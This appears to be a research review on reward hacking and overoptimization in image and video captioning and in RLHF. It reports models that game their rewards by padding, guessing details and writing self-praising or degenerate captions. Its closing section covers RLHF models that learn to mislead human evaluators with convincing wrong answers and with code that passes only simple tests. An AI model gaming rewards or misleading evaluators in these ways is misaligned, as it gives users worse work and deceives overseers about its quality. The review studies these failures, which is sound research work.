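Xing and colleagues compared the rewards using Prism, an evaluation in which a text-only model answers benchmark questions from the captions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

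| Captioning model | Charts (ChartQA) | Infographics (InfoVQA) | General (MMStar) | Average of 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, before training | 65.6 | 40.2 | 46.4 | 39.9 |
| Trained on UnifiedReward's scores | 54.9 | 33.6 | 45.4 | 38.4 |
| Trained on Qwen2.5-VL-3B's scores | 71.4 | 49.3 | 47.7 | 42.5 |
| Trained with CapRL | 80.5 | 64.8 | 55.0 | 48.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, untrained | 80.2 | 60.8 | 55.0 | 48.3 |

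With CapRL, the small model matched one 24 times its size. The model that padded its captions also improved on its starting point, so its captions had gained some useful information as well as padding. Xing and colleagues conclude that judges are "fundamentally unreliable" as rewards, which is a broad conclusion to draw from two small judges. The model trained on UnifiedReward's scores lost only 1.5 points on average, although a caption reading ":description" would be useless. Its sample caption is a full paragraph, so the version in the table probably predates the collapse to such captions.

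Prism is also very close to CapRL's own reward. Both have a version of the same text-only model answer questions from the caption alone. The table therefore shows that the captions help the model answer new questions, but it can't show whether they have faults that such questions don't reveal.

In a second, more independent experiment, Xing and colleagues trained other vision-language models on the captions, then tested them on questions about pictures the models were shown directly. Replacing the existing captions in one set of a million pictures with CapRL's raised the average over 12 benchmarks from 57.1 to 59.9. Doing the same with another set raised the average from 56.7 to 58.7. Xing and colleagues did not have people rate the captions.

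One question per picture was enough to raise the average over five benchmarks from 40.6 to 48.0, and three raised it to 48.5. The captioning model never sees the question, so even one question rewards it for covering whatever might be asked. Asking only once per caption gave 47.3, while asking four times gave 48.4, because the answering model favours certain positions in the list of options. Training on questions that the filter had rejected lowered the average by about one point. If the answering model can guess the answer without the caption, good and bad captions get the same reward.

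### The incentive to guess

CapRL gives a model little reason to leave out a detail it is unsure about. The answering model's instructions include examples with the option "Can not answer based on the caption". If a caption omits the colour of a flag, that option is the best choice, but it gets no reward, just like the wrong answer that would follow from naming the wrong colour. Mentioning a colour therefore increases the reward on average, however small the chance of being right, unless the error also causes a wrong answer to another question. In the earlier example of the dog on the beach, a guess increased the average CIDEr reward only if it had at least a one-in-five chance of being right.

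The reward also doesn't penalize a false statement about something that no question covers. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *VCap* and add that a model writing the questions tends to choose things that are prominent and easy to ask about.

One of the captions that Xing and colleagues present as a success seems to be a product of such incentives. It has eleven numbered sections describing a couple on a bench in front of a British flag, and two of them are about the flag. It includes guesses that the man "might be a naval or air force officer" and that some of the plants are green onions or garlic chives. Such hedged guesses give the answering model material for answering almost any question.

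### CapRL++ and the length of captions

In *CapRL++*, Yang, Xing and colleagues (2026) extended the method to video. They describe the share of correct answers as "hard-to-hack", but they found that captions kept growing during training because longer ones cover more possible questions. Eventually more than 30% of the outputs exceeded the maximum length. They therefore added a reward for staying short, which is 1 for captions of up to 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) and then falls linearly to 0 at 3,072.

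With this term, the captions settled at a stable length and did about as well on the video benchmarks, which means much of the extra text had been redundant. A model can still write roughly 1,500 English words before it loses any reward, which leaves plenty of room for listing details.

Another term rewards timestamps, half for the share that are well formed and half for whether they appear in chronological order. A caption with invented times could earn the full reward from this term. Yang and colleagues rely on the questions to check accuracy, and some of these ask when an event happens.

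CapRL++ raised Qwen3-VL-4B's average score on the video version of Prism from 41.2 to 47.5, while training the same model on a judge's scores raised it to 44.7. Yang and colleagues also compared the captions with detailed reference descriptions. In the table, recall is the share of the reference's content that the caption mentions, and precision is the share of the caption's content that the evaluation counts as correct.

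| Test | Recall before | Recall after | Precision before | Precision after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream-1K | 33.4 | 45.4 | 89.4 | 82.3 |
| CaReBench, actions | 23.9 | 40.6 | 81.5 | 70.5 |
| CaReBench, objects | 29.9 | 54.8 | 80.3 | 70.6 |

The captions mentioned far more, but a larger share of what they mentioned failed the check. Yang and colleagues attribute this to true details missing from the references and to occasional hallucinations, but they don't measure how much each contributed. On Dream-1K, they had already made the references more detailed and told the evaluating model to accept plausible extra details, so at least part of the drop there is probably real error.

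### Separate rewards for completeness and correctness

In *CCCaption*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) set out to stop models from adding false details. They plotted a training run that rewarded only completeness, meaning how many questions a caption answers. The reward kept rising, but late in training the share of correct statements dropped markedly. An AI model measured correctness, so the drop doesn't prove that people would have found the captions worse.

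Tang and colleagues also split the published CapRL model's captions into single statements and had a model check each against the picture. CapRL averaged 66.9, compared with 67.8 for the model it was trained from, and scored lower on seven of nine datasets. The drop is less than one point, though they call it a significant increase in hallucination. On a different benchmark, Yang and colleagues found that factuality rose slightly, from 79.3 to 80.5, while coverage rose from 59.3 to 73.7. CapRL training therefore seems to have changed the error rate per statement very little. But if the captions make more statements, as the higher coverage suggests, they probably also contain more false ones in total.

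CCCaption adds a second reward:

R = 0.05 × completeness + 0.95 × correctness

Completeness is scored as in CapRL, except that four models write the questions instead of one. For correctness, a program splits the caption into at most five statements, and a judge scores each from 0 to 1 for whether the picture supports it. Tang and colleagues chose such unequal weights because false statements are rare.

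Training Qwen3-VL-2B with each reward separately shows how a model can exploit each one. "Answered" is the score on Prism, and "supported" is the score on the check of individual statements.

| Reward | Charts, answered | Charts, supported | Text in pictures, answered | Text in pictures, supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 71.0 | 64.5 | 50.2 | 82.3 |
| Completeness only | 74.6 | 65.8 | 47.9 | 81.9 |
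| Correctness only | 71.6 | 68.1 | 40.5 | 83.6 |
| Both | 75.1 | 66.7 | 55.3 | 83.1 |

With the correctness reward alone, the share of questions about text in pictures that could be answered from the captions was almost ten points lower. The model may have avoided errors by leaving out whatever it might misread. With the completeness reward alone, the share of supported statements hardly changed, and on charts it went up. This effect is much weaker than the drop in the training plot.

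Using several models to write the questions should make it harder for a captioning model to exploit patterns in one model's questions. Captions from a model trained on the mixed questions averaged 45.9 over four benchmarks, compared with 44.1 for captions from a model trained on one model's questions. The advantage may come partly from the amount of data, since the average was 44.3 when training used 8,000 pictures instead of 44,000.

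The correctness reward is an average, so a model can also raise it by adding safe statements to dilute false ones. If a caption makes 40 statements and four are false, it scores 0.90 on average, assuming that the program picks statements at random and the judge makes no mistakes. Adding 40 obvious truths, such as that the sky is above the ground, raises the score to 0.95 without lowering completeness. The judge is also the same model that the captioning model started from, so it may overlook the same errors. The main experiments do not test for either weakness.

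### A witness and an adjudicator

VCap, the method of Lu and colleagues, brings back reference captions. A reward model receives the picture, a reference caption and the new caption. It lists facts that the new caption leaves out and statements that contradict the reference, then checks each against the picture. If the reference is wrong, the model goes by the picture. Lu and colleagues call the reference a "witness" and the picture an "adjudicator".

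They argue that even a weak reference can train a better captioning model than the one that wrote it. Imagine that a picture contains N facts, that the reference mentions m of them at random, and that the new caption gets e facts wrong, also at random. The reward model notices an error only if the reference mentions the same fact. The chance that every error escapes is

(N − m)/N × (N − m − 1)/(N − 1) × …, with e factors

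For a caption with 100 facts and three errors, the chance that no error is caught is 51% if the reference mentions 20 facts and 21% if it mentions 40. A more detailed reference catches more errors, but with any reference this chance is highest when the caption has no errors. A similar formula shows that once a caption has at least as many facts as the reference, adding correct facts always improves its chance of covering everything in the reference.

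The weak point is the assumption that errors occur at random. The untrained captioning model wrote the first set of references, and it probably left out the small, obscure details that the trained model is most likely to get wrong. A model could learn to guess about details that references usually omit, and the experiments do not test for this.

In practice the reward model gives three scores from 0 to 10 instead of calculating these probabilities. The scores are for correctness, completeness and text quality, weighted 0.05, 0.04 and 0.01. The text-quality score penalises repetition and self-praise, such as claiming that "all elements have been described". Dropping this score lowered the average on the CapMAS captioning benchmark only from 81.5 to 81.4. Lu and colleagues did not compare how often self-praise appeared with and without the score, so the penalty may have been unnecessary, or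 the benchmark may not detect the problem.

They also removed the reference or the picture from the reward model's input and trained the captioning model again.

| Reward model's input | Factuality | Coverage | CapMAS average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 76.3 | 71.3 | 77.9 |
| Picture and reference | 81.5 | 74.0 | 81.5 |
| Picture only | 76.3 | 70.2 | 77.7 |
| Reference only | 81.4 | 73.8 | 81.0 |

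When the reward model was given only the picture, like an ordinary judge, training on its scores brought no improvement on this benchmark, but nearly all of the gain remained when it was given only the reference. Removing the picture had a somewhat larger effect on a second benchmark, where the average fell from 73.3 to 71.7. Most of VCap's benefit therefore seems to come from comparing the caption with the reference, as CIDEr does, though by meaning instead of shared word sequences.

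Lu and colleagues then had the trained model write new references and used them to train a second version from the same starting point. They tested this version on 500 pictures against four much larger or commercial models. An AI judge compared the captions and flagged possible omissions and errors, and human annotators confirmed or rejected each one.

| Model | Average words per caption | Confirmed omissions | Confirmed errors |
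|---|---|---|---|
| VCap | 1,511 | 4,137 | 494 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 497 | 4,289 | 442 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 446 | 6,964 | 576 |
| GPT-5.4 | 372 | 7,997 | 996 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 351 | 9,749 | 593 |

VCap had the fewest omissions and made few errors for such long captions. But it used three times as many words as Seed to omit 4% fewer facts. The test counts omissions and errors but not length, which gives an advantage to a model that lists everything. The annotators did not say which caption they would rather read. The judge looked for errors by comparing captions, so it may also have missed false details that appear only in VCap's long captions.

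Lu and colleagues also used the annotations to check the reward. For pairs of captions of the same picture, the reward's ranking matched the ranking from the human verdicts 61.1% of the time. They compare this with 50% for random choice, but they counted ties as agreement, so the true margin over chance is probably smaller.

### Rewriting captions with the help of similar pictures

*Re3Cap* (Jia, Dong and colleagues, 2026) keeps existing rewards and changes the captions that the model learns from. For each picture, it finds the three most similar pictures in a large captioned collection and picks out the statements that recur in their captions. It then searches again with the model's own caption as the query. Statements that recur only in the first search's results point to omissions, and those that recur only in the second's point to hallucinations. The model rewrites its caption using these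 hints, and the reward scores the new version. Training then teaches the model to produce such captions from the picture alone.

With a CLIP-based reward, ordinary GRPO barely changed Qwen2-VL-7B's object score, which went from 69.5 to 69.0. Re3Cap raised it to 75.3. Re3Cap also helped with two other rewards, especially in describing relations between objects.

Jia and colleagues wanted better samples partly because reinforcement learning had made the model's captions less varied, as it did with CIDEr. They rewarded a model for captions that retrieve pictures similar to the original. The trained model scored higher on BLEU-4 than the untrained one when each wrote one caption per picture, but the untrained model did better when only the best of many captions counted.

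The hints do not fix a flawed reward, because a rewritten caption can still score well for the wrong reasons. They may also bring back an older problem, because similar pictures show what a scene usually contains. A photograph of a table without a fork could therefore produce a hint to mention a fork. The object score combines missing and invented objects in a single number, so readers cannot tell from it whether this happened.

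## Did captioning show the same rise and fall in quality as RLHF?

In RLHF, researchers have seen quality rise and then fall as they trained models harder on the same reward. Captioning studies found gains with some rewards and losses with others, but hardly any tracked quality during training. Most compared the finished model with its starting point, which doesn't show whether quality rose before it fell or when it peaked. The closest match to the RLHF pattern comes from news summarization, where training with SCST on an overlap metric made summaries much harder to read.

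### Asking people at several strengths of training

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used RLHF with a KL penalty to train language models to summarize Reddit posts. To test how far they could optimize against the reward model, they trained a series of models on an early version of it, each with a different penalty strength. Human labelers compared each model's summaries with those written by the posts' authors. Labelers preferred the model's summaries more often after light optimization, but less and less as optimization increased further, even though the reward model predicted continued gains. Eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with the labelers' preferences.

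Stiennon and colleagues' two final models had KL divergences of 14 and 18 from their starting points. The overoptimized summaries shown in their paper come from a model with a divergence of 250. The summaries are long, poor and full of quirks, but they still roughly convey the post's content.

The same study tested ROUGE, the family of overlap metrics that includes ROUGE-L. It used best-of-N sampling, which involves no training. The starting model writes N summaries, and the one with the highest score is kept. The resulting divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.2 for N = 8 and 6.6 for N = 2,048, the largest number tried. Quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level with ROUGE than with a reward model. ROUGE also became less informative as the summaries improved. Its rankings matched labelers' preferences in about 57% of comparisons between summaries from the supervised model, but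 in only about 50%, no better than chance, for summaries from the model trained on human feedback.

This experiment compares a metric of the kind used in captioning with a learned reward on the same scale, and both show a peak. But best-of-N can only choose among texts that the starting model generates, so it is unlikely to produce the strings of function words that reinforcement learning on ROUGE-L produced in visual storytelling.

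### The gold reward model

Each point on such a curve requires many human comparisons, so Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimized a language model against a proxy, by reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, and scored the results with the gold model.

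One of their test questions was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. Out of 100, it was an answer about a tornado, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. Out of 30,000, the top answer by proxy score had a high gold score again. Results for single questions are erratic, but averaged over many questions, the gold score followed a smooth curve.

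Gao and colleagues described the curve in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence. The gain in gold score over the starting model is

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

The constants α and β differ between best-of-n and reinforcement learning, and this β is not the strength of the KL penalty. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how soon it starts to fall. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula to samples of up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on samples of up to 60,000, and its predictions held. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

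To find the peak for reinforcement learning, we set the slope, α − β log d − β, to zero. This gives

d* = exp(α/β − 1)

and a gain of βd* at that point. With invented constants of α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d* = exp(1.5) = 4.48, which is a KL divergence of 20, and the gain there is 0.90. The next table follows this curve further and adds one with a lower β.

| KL divergence | d | Gold gain, β = 0.20 | Gold gain, β = 0.15 |
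|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 0.90 | 1.23 |
| 64 | 8.0 | 0.67 | 1.50 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0.00 | 1.52 |
| 225 | 15.0 | −0.62 | 1.41 |

Cutting β by a quarter moves the peak from a divergence of 20 to one of 106 and raises it from 0.90 to 1.55.

The table also shows that a single comparison with the starting model can fail to detect a decline in quality. With β = 0.20, a researcher who tested only the model at a KL divergence of 64 would report a gain of 0.67 and not see that quality had been falling since a divergence of 20. Under this formula, whatever the constants, the gain returns to zero at e times the peak distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. If quality followed this curve, a model that ends up worse than its starting point has gone far past the peak.

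### What moves the peak

An imprecise reward doesn't by itself make quality fall. Suppose the proxy equals the gold score plus independent noise, and both have a normal distribution. Picking answers with high proxy scores then also picks lucky noise, so the gold score rises by only a fraction of the proxy's gain:

variance of gold / (variance of gold + variance of noise)

If the two variances are equal, half of the gain in proxy score is real, so the gold score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to training making the model's answers unlike those the proxy was trained on, so that the proxy's scores stop tracking quality. Captioning metrics failed in a similar way, since they matched human judgments of existing captions but not of the strange ones that reinforcement learning produced.

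Larger proxy reward models had a lower β, so quality peaked later and higher. In reinforcement learning, α hardly depended on proxy size. More training data also helped, though less regularly. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the proxies, but repeating the same comparisons four times did not.

The size of the language model mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters started better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. Adding a KL penalty made training settle earlier, much as stopping sooner would, but did not raise the gold score at a given divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

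They also found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. KL divergence can therefore locate the peak for one method, but it can't be used to compare how hard two methods have optimized. The two methods looked more alike when the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy score.

The design's main weakness is that the gold model is itself a reward model. It may share errors with the proxies, which would hide some overoptimization. The experiments also cannot detect any gap between the gold model's scores and what people want. Stiennon and colleagues' human comparisons are less precise but don't have this problem.

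### Later tests of the curve

The peak also appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) studied three methods that train a language model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. One of them, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses the same derivation as DiCO, the captioning method that compares a winning caption with losing ones. The researchers trained models of three sizes on the Reddit summaries with seven penalty strengths, and used GPT-4 to judge how often the models' summaries beat those in the dataset.

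For all three methods, this win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. When the penalty was weak, most runs peaked a quarter of the way through one pass over the data. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, overoptimized almost at once, while the largest, with 6.9 billion, showed little or no decline under one of the methods. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the data are stronger evidence for a curve with a peak than for that particular formula.

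Gao and colleagues had not found a clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues proposed one in September 2026. They treat the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of n such draws exceeds the average by about σ√(2 log n) when n is large. A divergence limit of K allows a choice among roughly e^K answers, which caps the gain at σ√(2K). The data impose a second cap. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and if only a share p of them suit a given prompt, the model knows something about roughly 2pM. Together, the caps give

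gain ≤ σ√(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

For example, if pM is 1,000, the data cap the gain at 3.90 standard deviations, and raising the divergence limit above 7.6 does not increase the gain. Doubling the data raises the cap only to 4.07.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with up to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score reached with each proxy grew as the square root of log M, although log M fitted nearly as well for the smallest proxy. They chose or reweighted existing answers instead of training a language model, so they have not yet shown that the rule holds for reinforcement learning or for human labels.

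Developers can also collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model during training. Gao and colleagues' formula predicts that splitting the same distance into k stages, each with a fresh reward model, adds βd log k to the gain. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested retraining in simulation and found that overoptimization shrank with each round, though the improvement began to level off after three rounds.

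A flawed reward doesn't always make quality rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) also lists steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement as possibilities. For instance, a proxy that is too high by the same amount for every answer still ranks answers perfectly and does no harm. A fall in captioning quality therefore doesn't imply an earlier rise.

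### Translation and summarization

Two studies from the early years of SCST used reinforcement learning on overlap metrics in other tasks and had people judge the results. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes a model trained first on human translations and then by reinforcement learning. The reward was GLEU, a metric related to BLEU, because BLEU works poorly on single sentences. GLEU counts matching sequences of one to four words and takes the lower of precision and recall. The researchers combined this reward with the supervised loss and stopped training when BLEU on held-out text no longer improved.

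For English to French, reinforcement learning raised the BLEU score of an ensemble of eight models from 40.35 to 41.16, but human ratings barely changed. On a scale from 0 to 6, people rated 500 of the ensemble's translations 4.46 on average before and 4.44 after. Human translations scored 4.82, so there was room to improve. The researchers noted that the BLEU gain was small and that 500 sentences may be too few to detect its effect, but they also suspected that BLEU didn't reflect translation quality well. They left reinforcement learning out of their later experiments on Google's own translation data.

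The damage was much clearer in summarization. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, used SCST to train a model to summarize news articles, with ROUGE-L as the reward. They also trained a version on a weighted sum of the SCST loss and the supervised loss. For 100 articles, five people rated each summary from 1 to 10.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
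|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Supervised and SCST mixed | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |
| SCST only | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |

The model trained only with SCST had the best ROUGE scores but the worst ratings. Its summaries tended to end in short, truncated sentences. One about a Formula 1 race ends with "In" and "And" as separate sentences, yet it scored 50.0 on ROUGE-1, while the supervised model's summary scored 41.6. When ROUGE-2 was the reward, summaries almost always reached the maximum length and often stopped abruptly.

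From each row of the table to the next, ROUGE rises, while the ratings rise slightly and then drop, as in the RLHF curve. But the rows are three separate models, not three stages of one training run. The small first rise in ratings could be due to chance, though the drop in readability is too large for that. Since the algorithm was SCST, this is good evidence that the method used in captioning can cause severe overoptimization with a metric based on word overlap.

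### How far did captioning models move?

Captioning papers seldom report KL divergence, so nobody can place their models on a curve like Gao and colleagues'. One example that Rennie and colleagues published allows a rough estimate. After SCST, the probability that their ensemble gave to its caption for a picture of a gull had risen from about 1.7% to about 80%. However the probabilities of other captions changed, the divergence for that picture must be at least

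0.80 log(0.80/0.017) + 0.20 log(0.20/0.983) ≈ 2.8

Picking the best of 40 samples would give about the same value. If the model came to write that caption every time, the divergence would be −log 0.017, or 4.1.

A model has to move much further from its starting version to settle on nonsense. Suppose it always writes the same 20-word string of repeated phrases, and the starting version typically gave each of those words a probability of 5%. The divergence is then 20 × −log 0.05, or about 60. CIDEr mostly rewards ordinary captions that were already likely under the starting model, which may be one reason training on it did less visible harm than training on CLIPScore. One picture is not enough to test this, and divergences for short captions are not directly comparable with those for long answers.

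### Where quality fell

The best evidence of real decline comes from training on reference-free scores. GPT-4V rated captions lower after SCST on CLIPScore and four similar scores than before. In *Reinforced Video Captioning with Entailment Rewards*, Pasunuru and Bansal (2017) found that training on BLEU raised BLEU but produced captions that people judged worse than those from cross-entropy training. They gave no figures for this comparison.

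In other cases, it is clear without human ratings that the captions are worse than what the model wrote before. Examples are SPICE-trained captions that repeat "with a bus" and a caption that consists only of ":description". *CIDEr-R* reports that, on datasets with much longer sentences than COCO's, models trained on CIDEr-D similarly repeated the same word several times to reach the length of the references.

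All these models ended training with a higher proxy reward and lower quality. It is unknown whether quality rose first, though raters could have settled this by judging captions from a few intermediate versions of each model.

### Where quality rose despite side effects

Pasunuru and Bansal also ran one of the few direct human tests of CIDEr as a reward. They mixed it with the supervised loss, and CIDEr-D rose from 44.6 to 51.0. On a sample of 250 videos, people found the new model's caption more relevant for 21.6% and the old model's for 13.6%, with no difference for the rest. The two models' captions were about equally readable.

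The CIDEr reward still had obvious flaws. During training, the sampled caption "a man and a whale are swimming in a pool" scored 192.5, although the human caption described a man and a woman. Pasunuru and Bansal therefore subtracted a penalty whenever a separate model judged that the human captions did not imply the generated one. People preferred the resulting captions for relevance over those from plain CIDEr training, by 18.4% to 11.6%. Training on plain CIDEr had improved the captions, but less than it would have without the metric's errors.

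Liu and colleagues' rater study on SPIDEr also found a net gain over cross-entropy training, as did most comparisons of audio captioning models trained on human preferences. For plain CIDEr on COCO pictures, the most common case, there is surprisingly little human evidence. Rennie, Liu, Rohrbach and their colleagues did not publish ratings that compare a CIDEr-only model with its starting point.

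An indirect comparison, however, suggests that people liked the CIDEr model's captions less than those of the cross-entropy model it started from, at least on pictures from outside COCO. In Cho and colleagues' test on 50 such pictures, their repaired CLIPScore model beat the CIDEr model by 20 percentage points but the cross-entropy model by only 7. The sample is small, and the workers never compared the CIDEr and cross-entropy models directly.

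The known side effects on COCO don't settle the question either. The captions invented more objects, used a smaller vocabulary and, in some versions, had broken endings. But despite these faults, they may have described the main objects better, and counting any one fault doesn't show whether the captions were better or worse overall.

### Where only the metrics disagree

Training on METEOR lowered CIDEr on COCO, but Rennie and colleagues published no ratings of the resulting captions, so the size of any loss in quality is unknown. A metric can also fall sharply with little or no loss of quality, as CIDEr did after Honda and colleagues fine-tuned on rare words.

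In *Transparent Human Evaluation for Image Captioning* (2021), raters scored human captions for COCO pictures well above those of four captioning models, mainly because the human captions covered more of what mattered in the pictures. But on the COCO leaderboard, which uses automatic metrics, the human captions ranked 250th. Because the study compares human captions with model captions, it cannot show whether reinforcement learning made any model worse.

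### The nearest thing to a curve

A few captioning studies varied the strength of optimization or tracked captions during training. Wang and Chan varied the weight on CIDEr, but both of their measures were automatic. Hu and colleagues tracked only one fault, broken endings, rather than overall quality. Tang and colleagues came closest to testing for the same rise and fall, in a run that rewarded only completeness. Their AI judge served much the same purpose as Gao and colleagues' gold model, but it measured only correctness and not the other qualities of a good caption.

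Luo and colleagues tested three weights on a retrieval reward by asking workers to pick the picture a caption described. The workers chose correctly more often with each increase in weight, so by this measure quality never fell, even though the highest weight had brought back repetition in the captions. But the workers only had to recognise the picture, and a garbled caption can be good enough for that.

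## Which captioning failures returned in RLHF?

Several captioning failures returned in RLHF. After RLHF, language models write longer, less varied answers and can get better at making wrong answers look right. They also tend to be overconfident, though reinforcement learning is only partly the cause. Broken grammar is rare when a KL penalty keeps the model near its starting point. RLHF also produced a tendency to agree with whatever the user believes, which has no counterpart in captioning.

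### Padding and length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of RLHF's apparent improvement comes from longer answers. They used PPO with a KL penalty to train 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three preference datasets. WebGPT contains people's choices between long answers to general questions, Stack takes its preferences from upvotes on technical forums, and RLCD's preferences come from a program that prompts a model for good and bad replies.

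The researchers grouped answers by length and compared the reward before and after reinforcement learning within each group. Any remaining gain could not be due to length.

| Preferences | Tokens per answer, before | Tokens per answer, after | Share of reward gain due to length | Win rate, reward model | Win rate, length reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 98% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 47% | 58% | 59% |
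| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 73% | 63% | 64% |

The win rates are how often AI judges preferred the new model's answer to that of the supervised model it started from. For the last column, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with the formula 1 − |length/L − 1|, where L is a target length such as 156 tokens. This reward depends only on the answer's length, yet it produced nearly the same win rates as a reward model trained on preferences.

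Even if AI judges favour long answers, that can't explain the whole result. The longest of eight answers sampled from the supervised WebGPT model averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of the time, while answers from the model trained on the length reward averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Training for length under a KL penalty had apparently also changed the content of the answers.

The preference data favoured longer answers only slightly, but the reward models favoured them strongly. Always choosing the longer answer would match the recorded preference in 56% of WebGPT pairs, 60% of Stack pairs and 63% of RLCD pairs. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and reward was 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 respectively. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models learned little from most pairs, and that their confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly favoured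 the longer answer.

Captioning models trained on METEOR or SPICE had a similar incentive, because both formulas deduct little for wrong additions. In both fields, extra text raises the reward on average. A longer answer to a question may be more useful, so part of the added length in RLHF may be what people wanted, but repeating "with a bus" three times doesn't improve a caption. RLHF also has no equivalent of the reference captions that set a target length under CIDEr-D. The closest match in captioning is a recent case in which a model trained on another AI model's scores wrote padded, self-praising captions.

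### Loss of variety

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared a supervised model for summarizing Reddit posts before and after RLHF. They sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts and measured variety by counting distinct word sequences, comparing sentences by meaning, and checking how often summaries contradicted or implied one another.

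The RLHF model's summaries of the same post were much less varied on the first two measures. The third showed no meaningful difference, so the summaries had become more alike in wording and content but not more logically consistent. Summaries of different posts also became more alike, but by much less. Similarly, training captioning models on CIDEr made samples for one picture nearly identical but had a milder effect on the range of captions across pictures.

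As in captioning, the model with less varied output did better when it gave a single answer. GPT-4 rated the RLHF model's summaries above the supervised model's on Reddit posts, and also on news articles, which the RLHF model had not trained on.

Kirk and colleagues also tested best-of-16 sampling, which uses the same reward model but no reinforcement learning. On the first two measures, its summaries of different posts were about as varied as the supervised model's, or more varied. The reward model alone therefore doesn't explain why summaries of different posts became more alike, which points to the training algorithm. The algorithm is also a likely cause in captioning, where training on a reward that used no references still shrank the vocabulary. A policy gradient reinforces whatever the model already samples often, whether the reward comes from CIDEr or a reward model.

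A KL penalty should preserve some variety. In the formula behind DiCO, the ideal model multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the penalty, so it doesn't put all the probability on one answer. But Kirk and colleagues used a weak penalty, with a β of 0.05. If one answer's reward is 0.1 higher than another's, its odds against the other grow by a factor of e², or about 7.4. If its reward is 0.5 higher, they grow by a factor of about 22,000.

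By this formula, a stronger penalty should give more variety. When Kirk and colleagues tried one, the summaries were lower in quality and those of the same post varied less. PPO only approximates the ideal model, so the formula may be a poor guide to what happens in practice.

The loss of variety is also harder to establish outside summarization. In tests on general instructions, Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful difference between the supervised and RLHF models. They suspect this is because their measures suit short texts, while RLHF models write longer answers and length affects the scores. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* reports that supervised and reward-based fine-tuning affect variety differently, depending on whether one measures it in next-token probabilities or in finished outputs. Some of the sameness users notice may therefore come from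 supervised training.

### Convincing falsehoods

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes models more accurate or only more convincing. In one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program to solve a problem. Both tasks have known correct answers, so the researchers could check the model's answers and people's judgments of them.

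They used three rewards. For the reading task, they used two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of such arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model. A pilot study had shown that people usually judge a program by running a few simple tests, so the third reward was given for passing the two simplest tests in the dataset.

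The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 computing students, who had ten minutes per program. They earned more for correct judgments and did not know which version of the model had produced an answer.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before | Evaluators' error rate, after | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after |
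|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more answers after RLHF, but barely more of the answers were correct. With the first reward, the evaluators were wrong more than half the time, which is worse than chance. The last two columns cover only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which problems it solved cannot explain the increase.

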